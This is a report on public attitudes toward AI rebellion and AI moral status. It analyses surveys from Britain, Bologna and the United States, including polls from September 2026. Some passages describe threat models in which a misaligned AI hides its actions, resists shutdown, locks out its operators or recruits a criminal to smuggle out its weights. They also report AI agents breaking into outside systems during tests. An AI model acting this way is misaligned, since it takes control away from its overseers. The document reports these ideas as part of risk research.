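# Public attitudes toward AI rebellion and toward the interests of AI systems

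## What counts as an AI rebellion, and three ways to compare AI interests with human ones

Public attitudes toward AI rebellion are people's beliefs about whether artificial intelligence (AI) might one day act against humans. Attitudes toward the interests of AI systems are beliefs about whether what happens to an AI system would matter morally, and how much it would matter compared with what happens to a person. Psychologists, political scientists and polling firms study both through polls, experiments and interviews. The research is young. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of 218 studies from 2014 to 2023, and 52% of the surveys in it date from 2022 or 2023.

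In this report, an AI rebellion, or AI uprising, means AI systems acting on their own against human control or human lives. If a gang plans a poisoning with a chatbot's help, that isn't a rebellion, however many people die, because the gang is using the chatbot as a tool.

### Four fears that polls run together

Someone who tells a pollster that AI is dangerous may be afraid of rebellion, misuse, dependence, redundancy or human extinction. Misuse is harm that people do with AI as a tool. Dependence and redundancy mean that people lose their skills or their jobs because AI does the work, even though nobody has attacked them. Extinction differs from the others because it is an outcome that could have more than one cause, such as a virus that terrorists designed with an AI's help, or machines that nobody can switch off.

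Specialists draw similar distinctions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts loss of control over AI under malfunctions, and effects on jobs and human autonomy under systemic risks. It has no separate heading for extinction, which is sensible because extinction could result from several of these risks.

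*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) instead classifies risks by which party, if any, intends harm. In misuse, it is the user. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Mistakes are cases where the system does not know that harm will follow, while structural risks arise among many people, organisations and AI systems with no single one at fault. The paper adds that real cases will mix these categories. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to smuggle out a copy of its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), which would be both rebellion and misuse.

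"Losing control of AI", a phrase that appears in polls, covers more than rebellion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves "loss of control" for scenarios in which advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control, with no clear way to regain it. This could happen if people deliberately released a highly autonomous system, or if AI systems slowly gathered economic, cultural and governmental influence. The gradual case looks more like dependence than an uprising, and a respondent who worries about losing control may be picturing either an uprising or this kind of dependence.

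Distinguishing rebellion from misuse also matters for policy, because reducing one risk can increase the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that misaligned general AI agents pose catastrophic risks, that aligned ones create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the misuse risk. An AI that always obeys its user will not rebel, but it will also help a user who wants to poison someone. Two survey respondents who are both "very worried about AI" can therefore want opposite policies.

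Polls from 2023 show how hard it is to rank these fears. YouGov and the AI Policy Institute polled about 1,000 registered American voters, in a survey summarised by Dreksler and colleagues. They found 75% very or extremely concerned about the use of AI to create a bioweapon, 70% about AI acting against human values or intentions, and 50% about AI causing human extinction. A British government survey in the same year asked adults to pick up to three risks from a list of nine, and 45% picked job losses, 34% humans losing control over AI, and 23% cybercrime and terrorism. Misuse therefore ranked slightly above AI acting against human intentions in the American poll, but well below loss of control in the British one. The two polls also covered different countries, listed different risks and asked people to respond in different ways.

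Dreksler and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet say firmly how people weigh AI risks against each other, which seems right given these figures. They also note that "concerned" may mean that the respondent thinks the event is likely, or only that it would be terrible if it happened. The extinction item is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify whether people or machines would start the events leading to extinction.

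### The film machine and the indifferent machine

In *The Terminator*, an artificial intelligence named Skynet sends killer robots to hunt people down. In *The Matrix*, machines have enslaved humanity and farm human bodies for electricity. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, reports that nearly all scientifically and philosophically informed writers on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) reject this picture of hostile machines and think the danger lies in indifference to people. He compares this indifference to that of motorway builders who destroy an anthill without hating ants. He also illustrates it with an example that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2003, in which a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips turns first the earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories.

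Eden's think-tank report is self-funded and ten years old, so his "nearly all" deserves some caution. But the account from Bengio and colleagues, which is more recent and far more heavily reviewed, has much the same structure. They call a system misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers, users or society intend, and they trace this to faults in goals and training. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A more capable system that has learned the wrong goal might hide what it is doing, or resist shutdown so it can keep pursuing that goal. Bengio and colleagues define the abilities that matter for loss of control by a system's observable outputs, and they state that in doing so they assume nothing about consciousness.

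Shah and colleagues describe the misaligned AI as an adversary, which sounds closer to Skynet. But they note that they use "know" in a very broad sense that includes a bias the system merely absorbed in training.

Experts make this mistake too. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the philosopher John Searle, lists three large misunderstandings in the public debate. One is confusing the risk from algorithms that make decisions autonomously with the risk from human-style ill will. MIRI was arguing for one side, but the confusion is easy to recognise.

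Both machines rebel under the definition above, which requires neither hatred nor a plan of conquest. But a survey question can measure concern about one and not the other. A respondent who finds *The Terminator* silly will answer no when asked whether robots will rise up against humanity, though she may be quite worried that a badly specified system will one day lock its operators out. When British researchers presented the public with eight stories about AI, including one about an uprising, the wording of that item considerably influenced which machine people had in mind.

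### What it would mean for an AI's interests to count

Sentience is the capacity for good and bad experiences, such as happiness and suffering. Harris and Anthis (2021) use the word this way in *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, a review of 294 academic works. A being's interests are the things that can go well or badly for it, from its own point of view. A dog has an interest in having water, but a car has no interest in having oil, even though it runs badly without it. Moral concern is how much a person thinks a being's treatment matters for the being's own sake. Sentience and interests are properties of the being, while moral concern is an attitude people hold toward it, so a survey can measure concern for AI systems without showing whether those systems feel anything.

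Now take the claim that an AI's interests are "comparable" to a human's. People can mean at least three things by it, of very different strength:

- **They count for something.** The suffering of a sentient AI is a reason, perhaps a small one, not to cause it.
- **They deserve some of the same protections.** The law might forbid cruelty to a sentient AI, for example, as it forbids cruelty to people.
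- **They count equally when the two conflict.** The same amount of suffering weighs the same, whether a human or an AI undergoes it.

A hypothetical survey respondent, Ingrid, accepts for the sake of argument that an AI system is sentient. She thinks making it suffer for fun would be wrong because of the harm to the system itself. She would support a law against such cruelty, but she finds the idea of giving the system a vote absurd. The interviewer then asks whom she would spare if a fault were about to cause both the AI and a human stranger an hour of the same pain, and she could protect only one. She chooses the stranger without hesitating, and makes the same choice when the AI would suffer for two hours and the stranger for one.

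Ingrid's position is consistent. If an hour of human pain has weight 1 and an hour of AI pain has weight *w*, the AI's interests count for something when *w* is above 0 and count equally when *w* is 1. Ingrid may set *w* at 0.1, in which case she would side with the AI once it faced more than ten hours of pain for the stranger's one. Or she may put humans first whatever the AI stands to lose, and consider the AI's interests only when no human has anything at stake. No fixed *w* describes that second view. A yes-or-no question about whether AI welfare deserves consideration would not distinguish either version of Ingrid from someone who sets *w* at 1.

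The test works only if the pain is the same on both sides. Someone who rescues a human before an AI because the human has more to lose may still give equal interests equal weight. Ingrid could give the AI's pain less weight for various reasons. If her reason is that the AI is not biological, researchers call her view substratism.

Support for protections is hard to place between the weak claim and the strong one, because people can support them for reasons other than the AI's interests. Harris and Anthis describe scholars who favour moral consideration for artificial entities because it benefits human society, especially people's moral character. A respondent could support a cruelty law for that reason alone and think that the AI's own interests don't matter. Rights, legal or moral, are also only one way of giving a being consideration, so a person who rejects "robot rights" may still think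 that some ways of treating AIs are wrong.

The weak claim is common among scholars who write on the subject. Harris and Anthis scored 192 works from 1 (forcefully against moral consideration for artificial entities) to 5 (forcefully for it), and the average was 3.8. They read this as widespread agreement that at least some such entities could warrant consideration in the future, if not already. They note that their search would have missed scholars who find the subject too absurd or irrelevant to mention, but also that scholars who consider it absurd may be more motivated than others to write about it, in order to criticise it. It is therefore unclear whether the average overstates or understates support among scholars as a whole.

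### How pollsters measure opinion

Pollsters estimate what a country thinks by questioning a sample of its people. The sample is representative if it matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education, either because the pollsters recruited people to match or because they weighted the answers afterwards. The most reliable basis is a probability sample, in which everybody has a known chance of selection. A cheaper alternative is an opt-in panel, whose members volunteer to answer questionnaires online. Dreksler and colleagues report that, of 112 studies of attitudes to AI, 18% used probability samples, 39% used online samples adjusted with quotas or weights, and 43% used unadjusted online samples.

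The margin of error for a random sample depends on the number of respondents. With 1,000 respondents and opinion evenly split, it is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031, or about 3 percentage points either way. The 1.96 corresponds to a 95% confidence level, which means that if a pollster drew many samples, about 95% of the ranges she computed would contain the true share. For a subgroup of 250 people, the margin doubles to about 6 points. The margin of error covers only chance variation in who is sampled. It does not reflect other ways a panel of volunteers can differ from the public, and a larger sample does not fix a bad question.

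Small percentages are particularly easy to misread. Pew Research found that between 4% and 7% of respondents from online opt-in sources give bogus answers, which systematically favor the positive option. If 5% of such a panel say they would save a machine before a person, it may be that nobody in the panel would.

Sincere respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which survey researchers call acquiescence. When the effect is strong, a majority of one sample can agree that "AI will turn against humanity" while a majority of another agrees that "AI will never turn against humanity." Researchers usually guard against this by showing each statement to half the sample or by asking people to choose between two opposed statements.

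People also make up some survey answers on the spot. In 2022 the polling firm Ipsos asked about a politician who did not exist, and 6% of respondents claimed to know "a great deal" about him, with another 6% claiming "a fair amount". Dreksler and colleagues draw on a view from political science, John Zaller's, that people answer a survey question by averaging over whatever considerations are in their minds at that moment. Experience gives people many considerations about taxes or hospitals but hardly any about the suffering of a sentient machine, so the previous question or a recent film may largely determine their answers. A "don't know" option lets people without a view say so, but only 11% of the survey questions in the database offered one.

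Harris and Anthis found five papers with surveys on whether artificial entities might warrant moral consideration in the future. Agreement ranged from 9.4% to 70%. The surveys differed in their wording and in the nationality of their respondents, who included students and members of the World Transhumanist Association. Harris and Anthis found it difficult to identify any general trend.

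## A British survey of eight stories about AI, one of them an uprising

In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) presented a sample of the British public with eight common stories about AI, including one about an uprising. They asked whether people had heard each story, how they felt about it and whether they thought it would come true. The sample came from an online market research panel that GfK managed for the BBC. The researchers invited all of the panel's more than 20,000 members, and 1,078, roughly one in twenty, chose to answer. They then weighted the answers to match the UK population.

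The first question about AI was whether respondents had heard of it, and 85% had. The questionnaire ended there for the rest, so roughly 916 people judged the stories. They first described AI in their own words, then read a short definition, and then saw the eight stories in random order. This order is a strength because the researchers collected the descriptions before suggesting any particular picture of AI.

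### Four hopes, each with a fear attached

The stories come from *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019), which surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and found four recurring hopes. People hope that AI will let them live much longer (immortality), free them from work (ease), fulfil their desires (gratification) and give them power over others (dominance). Cave and Dihal match each hope with a fear and see control as the link between them. Someone who uses technology to stay alive may end up more machine than human (inhumanity). People freed from work can become redundant (obsolescence), and a machine that meets every desire may leave people with no use for each other (alienation).

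In the British paper, Cave and colleagues pair the hope of dominance with the fear of uprising, in which a people's own AI-enabled power turns on them. They describe dominance as the way to protect the good life that the other hopes promise, with AI supplying powerful new means of defence. But a weapon that can defeat any enemy can also defeat its owner, who has little left to fight with if he has handed his defence over to it and it stops obeying him. Skynet fits the pattern, since in *The Terminator* it starts out as an American defence network.

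Cave and colleagues think their results partly support this pairing, because respondents had heard of each hope about as often as its matching fear. In three of the pairs, the gap is 2 to 6 percentage points. In the fourth it is 14 points, with 44% having heard the uprising story and 30% the dominance story. Many people have evidently heard of AI rebelling without hearing of the military ambition that is supposed to lie behind it.

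### The results for uprising

The table gives the main results as percentages, with the most worrying stories first.

| Story | What AI might do | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | Make us over-reliant and replace people in jobs and relationships | 55 | 51 | 8 | 35 | 12 |
| Alienation | Suit us so well that we prefer it to people | 20 | 51 | 8 | 18 | 25 |
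| Uprising | Enable computers to become "more powerful than us" | 44 | 45 | 7 | 30 | 16 |
| Inhumanity | Make our bodies more machine than human | 13 | 38 | 8 | 12 | 30 |
| Dominance | Strengthen our military with smarter weapons | 30 | 34 | 17 | 42 | 7 |
| Gratification | Become the perfect friend | 16 | 30 | 11 | 18 | 26 |
| Immortality | Improve medicine until we could live forever | 19 | 21 | 25 | 19 | 28 |
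| Ease | Do more everyday tasks for us | 53 | 13 | 29 | 48 | 5 |

Uprising was the third best-known story and the one that excited the fewest people. In answer to a separate question, 20% of respondents aged 16 to 34 expected it to affect them personally within their lifetime, as did 23% of those aged 35 to 54 and 21% of those aged 55 or over. The lack of any age pattern is odd, because a 20-year-old has far more years left in which it could happen. Respondents may have been reporting how seriously they took the story, without thinking much about dates.

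More men (48%) than women (39%) had heard the uprising story, and more people from the higher social grades (47%) than from the lower ones (39%). The class difference surprised Cave and colleagues because British tabloids often illustrate AI news with the robot from *The Terminator*. They suggest that more men knew the story because science fiction was aimed at adolescent boys for most of its history.

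Obsolescence and alienation, two stories in which no machine turns on anybody, each worried 51%, against 45% for uprising. The comparison with obsolescence is unfair because that item covers over-reliance, job loss and the loss of human company, and a person who minded any of these had reason to be concerned. Cave and colleagues acknowledge that they included relationships and socialising in it by an oversight. Alienation is a fairer comparison. It worried more people than uprising did, although only 18% thought it likely.

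The dominance story is the survey's closest item to a question about people using AI to do harm, which American pollsters directly contrasted with an AI uprising in September 2026. More people thought dominance likely than uprising (42% against 30%), but fewer were concerned about it (34% against 45%). The wording probably lowered concern, since the item is about "our" military, which puts respondents on the side with the smarter weapons.

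### Did most people think an uprising likely?

Respondents answered on scales from 1 to 10. On the question about feelings, 1 meant concerned and 10 meant excited. Cave and colleagues counted scores of 1 to 3 as concerned and 8 to 10 as excited, and they used the same cut-offs for "unlikely" and "likely". They counted scores of 4 to 7 in neither group. If everyone gave a score, this middle group was the largest on both questions, with 48% (100 − 45 − 7) on feelings about an uprising and 54% (100 − 30 − 16) on its likelihood.

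Cave and colleagues write that most respondents felt four of the stories were likely to come true, including uprising. But in their own table, no story was considered likely by a majority. Ease ranked highest at 48%, and only 30% thought uprising likely.

The claim might hold on a looser count. The midpoint of the scale is 5.5, so a person who answered 6 or 7 leaned towards "likely". If such people made up a little over 20 of the 54 percentage points in the middle, a majority did lean that way. This is quite possible, but the paper doesn't break down the middle scores. The published figures do show that about twice as many people thought an uprising likely as thought it unlikely. Cave and colleagues may have meant only this, because they go on to contrast these four stories with four that more people thought unlikely than likely.

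The 30% also leaves out respondents who had never heard of AI. If it is a share of those who saw the stories, it comes to about 275 people, or 26% of the full sample.

The paper also reports average scores, which make uprising look worse. Uprising averages 3 on the scale from concern to excitement, the same as obsolescence and below alienation's 4. These averages deserve little weight, because at least one of them is hard to reconcile with the reported percentages. Immortality averages 7, although 21% of people scored it 3 or lower and only 25% scored it 8 or higher. Even if everyone in the first group chose 3 and everyone in the second chose 10, the remaining people, who could score it no higher than 7, would have to average more than 6.

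### "More powerful than us"

The full text of the uprising item is "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us." It doesn't mention revolt, harm, disobedience or any wish on the computers' part. A respondent could give it a 10 for likelihood because computers already beat people at chess, or because she expects them to run most of the economy under human direction. The paper does not state whether respondents also saw the label "Uprising". If they didn't, then 45% were concerned about computers becoming more powerful than people, and an unknown share of them had a rebellion in mind.

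The word "might" is a further problem, because someone who rates how likely it is that AI *might* do something could be agreeing only that it is possible. But all eight items contain the word, so it can't explain why people rated uprising above immortality.

The German survey in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked 1,100 participants separately about AI that "is more intelligent than humans" and AI that "can no longer be controlled by humans", both within ten years. On average, participants rated loss of control 18 for how much they expected it and 57 for how risky they found it. They rated misuse by criminals 68 on both. These are average ratings on scales that also run below zero, not percentages of participants. A Swedish questionnaire in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) asked whether AI development will lead to superintelligent machines that become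 "impossible for humans to control". Both questions about control come closer to describing a rebellion than the British wording does, though neither mentions an attack.

An earlier British poll used much harsher language. The British Science Association found in 2016 that 36% of people believed the development of AI threatens the long-term survival of humanity, according to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016). The poll had more than 2,000 responses, as Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* reported. In the later survey, only 30% thought it likely that computers would become more powerful than people. The two results are compatible because something can pose a threat without being likely to happen, people could also endanger humanity by misusing AI, and a score of 8 out of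 10 is a demanding standard for "likely".

### What people wrote before they saw the stories

Cave and colleagues asked, "How would you describe Artificial Intelligence (AI) to a friend?", and 622 people answered. Of these, 42% wrote about computers doing things like learning, thinking or making decisions, which the researchers accepted as a plausible definition. A more widely repeated finding is that 156 people, or 25%, mentioned robots.

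That 25% is 156 of the 622 written answers, or about 14% of all 1,078 respondents. The paper's abstract calls it a share of "respondents", and *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) cites the survey as a sign that a quarter of the British population conflates AI with robots. Mentioning robots doesn't always mean confusing them with AI, since many robots use AI and a robot is an easy example to give a friend.

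Cave and colleagues worry that people who picture AI with a body will think about killer robots with guns and overlook problems such as biased algorithms. This is a reasonable hypothesis, and they could have tested it, at least roughly, because they had each person's description of AI and scores for uprising. But they do not report whether the people who wrote about robots were more concerned about uprising, or thought it more likely, than the people who wrote about thinking computers.

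Thirty-six answers didn't describe AI but briefly expressed anxiety, with words such as "scary" or "creepy". The paper takes its title from a respondent who wrote "scary robots". Counting longer replies, 7.7% volunteered some anxiety. One person found AI "a bit worrying" and felt that "we might lose control of our lives if AI takes over". Cave and colleagues infer that a significant minority see AI as inevitably or inherently bad. One-word answers are weak evidence for this, because someone might also write "scary" if they thought only that AI could go badly, or if they wanted to finish the survey quickly. The answers do show that fear came to mind for a few dozen people before any researcher had mentioned it.

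Only 14 people, about 2% of those who wrote an answer, mentioned fiction, and every specific work they named was a film or television series. Six named *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, two *The Terminator*, two *Star Trek*, one *I, Robot* and one *Star Wars*. *A.I.* is about a robot boy who wants his mother to love him, and it may have been named most often because its title matches the term respondents had to describe. *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*, which feature machines in revolt, received three mentions in total. Cave and colleagues rightly call the numbers too small to support conclusions. Experiments are needed to find out whether films cause fear, because respondents had not been asked about films and people can absorb an idea from a film without citing it.

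Sixty-two percent of respondents felt unable to influence AI's development. When they explained why, they complained that other people controlled it. They wrote that companies will go ahead regardless, that scientists don't listen to the public, and that governments are too weak to restrain "the maniacs creating Artificial Intelligence".

### The same eight stories in Bologna

Sartori and Bocca (2022), in *Minding the gap(s)*, reused the eight stories at the University of Bologna. They emailed a questionnaire to all students and staff, and 5,391 people completed it. They acknowledge that the sample is not representative of Italy, and 77% of respondents were under 30. Partners at Umeå University in Sweden and at Italy's National Research Council ran parallel surveys, but AI4Europe's *What idea of AI?*, a page about the project, reports that these had more trouble collecting data.

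In Sartori and Bocca's version of the uprising item, AI could make computers so powerful and autonomous that they "no longer need human control". This is closer to a rebellion than the British sentence, but it could also describe something harmless, such as a driverless train.

In Bologna, 90% of women and 81% of men were concerned about this story, or 86% overall. This is almost double the British figure, probably mostly because the answer format was different. Practically everyone in Bologna was either concerned or excited, so there was no middle group. If the middle group is excluded from the British results, 87% of the remaining respondents were concerned (45 out of every 52). The close match may be partly luck, since the same calculation for the immortality story gives 46% in Britain, against 71% in Bologna.

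The order of the fears held up better. Alienation again worried the most people (94%), followed by obsolescence (88%) and then uprising.

Expectations were quite different in Bologna, where 29% of women and 18% of men thought an uprising likely in the next 15 years. Sartori and Bocca round this to three respondents in ten, but the overall figure is 24%. Uprising ranked second from last among the eight stories in Bologna, ahead only of immortality, but fourth most likely in Britain. The more explicit wording in the Bologna survey could explain the lower ranking, since it is easier to believe that computers will become powerful than that they will stop needing people to control them. The 15-year limit, the country and the youth of the sample could also have contributed, and the two surveys aren't enough to separate these explanations.

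Sartori and Bocca treat the 24% as a sign that the public's ideas about AI have moved away from technical reality. Citing works from 2016 and 2017, they call uprising one of the scenarios that experts most discredit. That claim is harder to defend now that international expert reviews list loss of control among the risks of general-purpose AI. Both surveys also predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they record what people thought before most of them had talked to a chatbot.

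Respondents with a degree in computing were less likely than those with no background in it to think an uprising likely (19% compared with 27%), but they were nearly as likely to be concerned (83% compared with 88%). Most respondents who were strongly in favour of developing AI further were also concerned about computers that no longer need human control, including 83% of the women and 73% of the men.

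## American polls of September 2026: AI acting alone, or people misusing it

By September 2026, AI agents being tested had entered outside computer systems, and industry leaders had called for slower development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 69% of Americans had followed the news about a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

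Three other pollsters asked American adults that month about harm from AI. Public First, a London firm, polled for *Politico*, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the results. YouGov did the fieldwork for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*. Quinnipiac University published its findings as *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The dates and sample size for the Quinnipiac poll come from Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

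| Pollster | Dates in September | Adults | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | 13–15 | 2,064 | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| YouGov | 16–18 | 2,051 | AI models acting on their own to harm people, and people using them to do harm | Most worried about AI acting on its own, and even more about people using it |
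| Quinnipiac | 24–27 | 1,202 | Whether future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 | 1,202 | Which is more concerning, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming it | 52% humans, 33% agents |

The margins of error are 2.2 points for Public First, 2.5 for YouGov and 3.5 for Quinnipiac.

### What a forced choice hides

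Quinnipiac made people choose between the two fears. 52% picked humans misusing AI, 33% picked AI agents acting alone, 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, and 12% gave no opinion. The agents option comes closer to describing a rebellion than anything in the British survey of eight stories, because it describes autonomous AI doing the harm.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. The poll question doesn't support the word "much", because it measures how many people worry more about misuse than about AI acting alone, not how much more they worry. Respondents had to pick one even if they were very worried about both or barely worried about either.

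CBS News reports that a majority of its sample held each worry, so some respondents must have held both. The 2023 poll by YouGov and the AI Policy Institute gives an idea of how many people might, with 75% concerned about bioweapons and 70% about AI acting against human values. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45% of the sample (75 + 70 − 100) had both concerns. A 5-point gap between two separate questions could therefore become something like Quinnipiac's 19-point gap when people have to choose between the two worries, without anybody changing their mind.

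Misuse came out ahead of AI acting alone in all three of these American polls. But misuse has many possible culprits, including criminals, armies, companies and foreign governments, and a respondent who feared any of them had a reason to choose it. CBS News' *New poll shows Americans are worried about AI harm before midterms*, for example, reports that a large portion of Americans believe other countries could use AI models to harm humans.

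The recent incidents are also hard to classify. When an agent breaks into a computer system during a badly controlled test, it has acted on its own, but people built it and ran the test. A respondent who blames the company could reasonably answer "humans". In the same Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so many respondents may have reasoned this way. The 52% could therefore include people who had such incidents in mind.

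Some poll questions still don't separate AI acting alone from people misusing it. In an October Ipsos poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, Americans rated various risks from the growth of AI. AI hacking secure computer systems ranked highest, with 73% calling it a high risk, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. That description covers both a criminal using a chatbot to hack and an AI agent hacking without being told to.

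### Which answers make up the headline

The *Politico* result depends heavily on which answers one adds together. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) gives each answer separately for people who voted for Donald Trump and for Kamala Harris in 2024, so the answers can be added in three ways. The figures are percentages.

| Answers counted | All adults | Trump voters | Harris voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17 | 17 | 17 |
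| Almost certain or significant | 37 | 34 | 43 |
| Almost certain, significant or moderate | 63 | 61 | 72 |

Depending on which figures are chosen, a journalist could accurately report that one American in six thinks AI is almost certain to destroy humanity, or that most Americans see at least a moderate risk of it. The two camps could likewise be reported as agreeing perfectly or as differing by 11 points. The Express Tribune gives slightly lower totals for the bottom row, 60% and 70%, and describes the overall figure of 63% as "about two-thirds", which is a little high.

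The "moderate" answers deserve the least weight. "Almost certain" is a rough statement of probability, but a "moderate" risk could mean 5% or 50%, and someone might call even a 1% chance moderate because the outcome would be so terrible.

Counting only people who were very concerned also lowers Quinnipiac's 73% to 38%. Quinnipiac's wording is looser than Public First's, because a person can worry that future AI "could potentially" threaten human survival while thinking it unlikely that AI will destroy anyone. This may be why Quinnipiac's total is 10 points higher.

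In the October poll by Ipsos, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. The strict counts are fairly close, at 33%, 37% and 38%, though this is partly luck, since a high risk, a significant risk and strong concern are different things. Still, "a bit more than a third of Americans take the possibility very seriously" summarizes these polls better than any of the larger figures.

Poll results also depend on which answers are offered. When Public First asked whether to pause or continue AI development, 48% chose a pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Presumably, many people who choose a pause when the only alternative is to continue would choose slower development if it were offered.

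### Earlier questions about extinction

YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 for Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The questionnaire defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each task, and asked what such machines would mean for humanity. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) published a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a cautious approach to AI. A blog essay, SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), reports a third YouGov poll, for Yahoo News in October 2025. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports the most recent poll from before the July incidents, which was for the magazine *The Argument*.

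| Date | Respondents | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | 2,000 adults | High-level machine intelligence would be extremely bad, possibly leading to human extinction | 12% |
| July 2023 | 1,001 voters | AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | About 75% |
| October 2025 | 1,770 adults | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
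| September 2026 | 2,064 adults | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| September 2026 | 1,202 adults | They are concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| October 2026 | 2,545 adults | There is a high risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% |

Most of the variation in the table comes from question wording, so the figures do not show that fear of extinction rose from 12% to 73% in eight years. The 2018 figure is low because respondents had to choose the worst answer on the list, and because the question concerned a specific and very advanced kind of AI. Another 22% thought this kind of AI would be "on balance bad".

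The July 2023 question is the best match for Quinnipiac's, because both are about whether AI *could* threaten human survival. About three in four people said yes in 2023, and 73% were concerned in 2026, which gives no sign of a surge. The comparison is imperfect, because people can believe in a threat without being concerned about it, and one poll sampled voters while the other sampled all adults.

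The questions from October 2025 and June 2026 also look alike, as both ask whether the end of humanity is likely. Yet the June figure is 26 points lower, about half the October figure of 53%. Some respondents may think that AI could "destroy humanity" by ruining human life without killing everyone, and the 53% includes people who said only "somewhat likely". Since these two polls differ so much and both came before the July incidents, a difference between one pollster's figure from before the incidents and another's from after them would have to be very large to be good evidence that opinion had changed.

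Other results from 2023 were also near one half. The figures for two extinction questions in that year's supplement to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, an American series on attitudes to sentient AI, were 47.9% and 51.5%, close to the AI Policy Institute's 50%.

### Before and after the incidents

Following one question over time is a better way to look for an effect. Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more good than harm or more harm than good in people's "day-to-day life". Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) gives the first two results in a trend table.

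| Date | More harm | More good | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

*More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that the March poll reached 1,397 adults by phone, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. The margin for the difference between two independent polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, here √(3.3² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.8. The true change between March and September could therefore range from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3. This range allows for a small increase in pessimism after the incidents, but not for another jump of 11 points.

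So the large rise came before the incidents. Worry about jobs is one plausible cause, because the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% over the same eleven months.

Fear of rebellion could have risen sharply after the incidents without much changing the answers to this question, which is about daily life. A person can find a chatbot useful every day and still fear that a later system will kill her. Some people must hold roughly this view. In September, 73% were concerned about human survival and 34% expected more good than harm in daily life, so at least 7% of respondents were in both groups.

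Other repeated questions are no more decisive. The Straits Times reports that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society in September, compared with 36% in August. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if the August poll was about as large, chance alone could produce a 3-point difference. Gallup (2026) found that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, but it had been 40% in 2023. Most Americans already wanted slower development in July 2023, when a poll published by Axios found 72% in favor of slower development and 8% in favor of faster. In October 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

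Party differences have changed more clearly. Zhang and Dafoe found in 2018 that Democrats were more supportive of developing AI than Republicans, after controlling for traits such as age, education and income. In the October 2026 poll reported by The Pulse of NH, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society, and 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

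President Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, which may have discouraged Republicans from voicing concern. But these polls can't show when the gap opened. In July 2023, Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to agree that AI could threaten humanity's existence, though the question was loosely worded and most people in both parties agreed.

None of this gives a good estimate of how the incidents affected fear of rebellion in particular. To measure that, a pollster would need to have asked the same question about autonomous AI before July and again afterwards. Experiments that show alarming articles to randomly chosen readers can test the effect of news more directly.

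### Where the fear ranks

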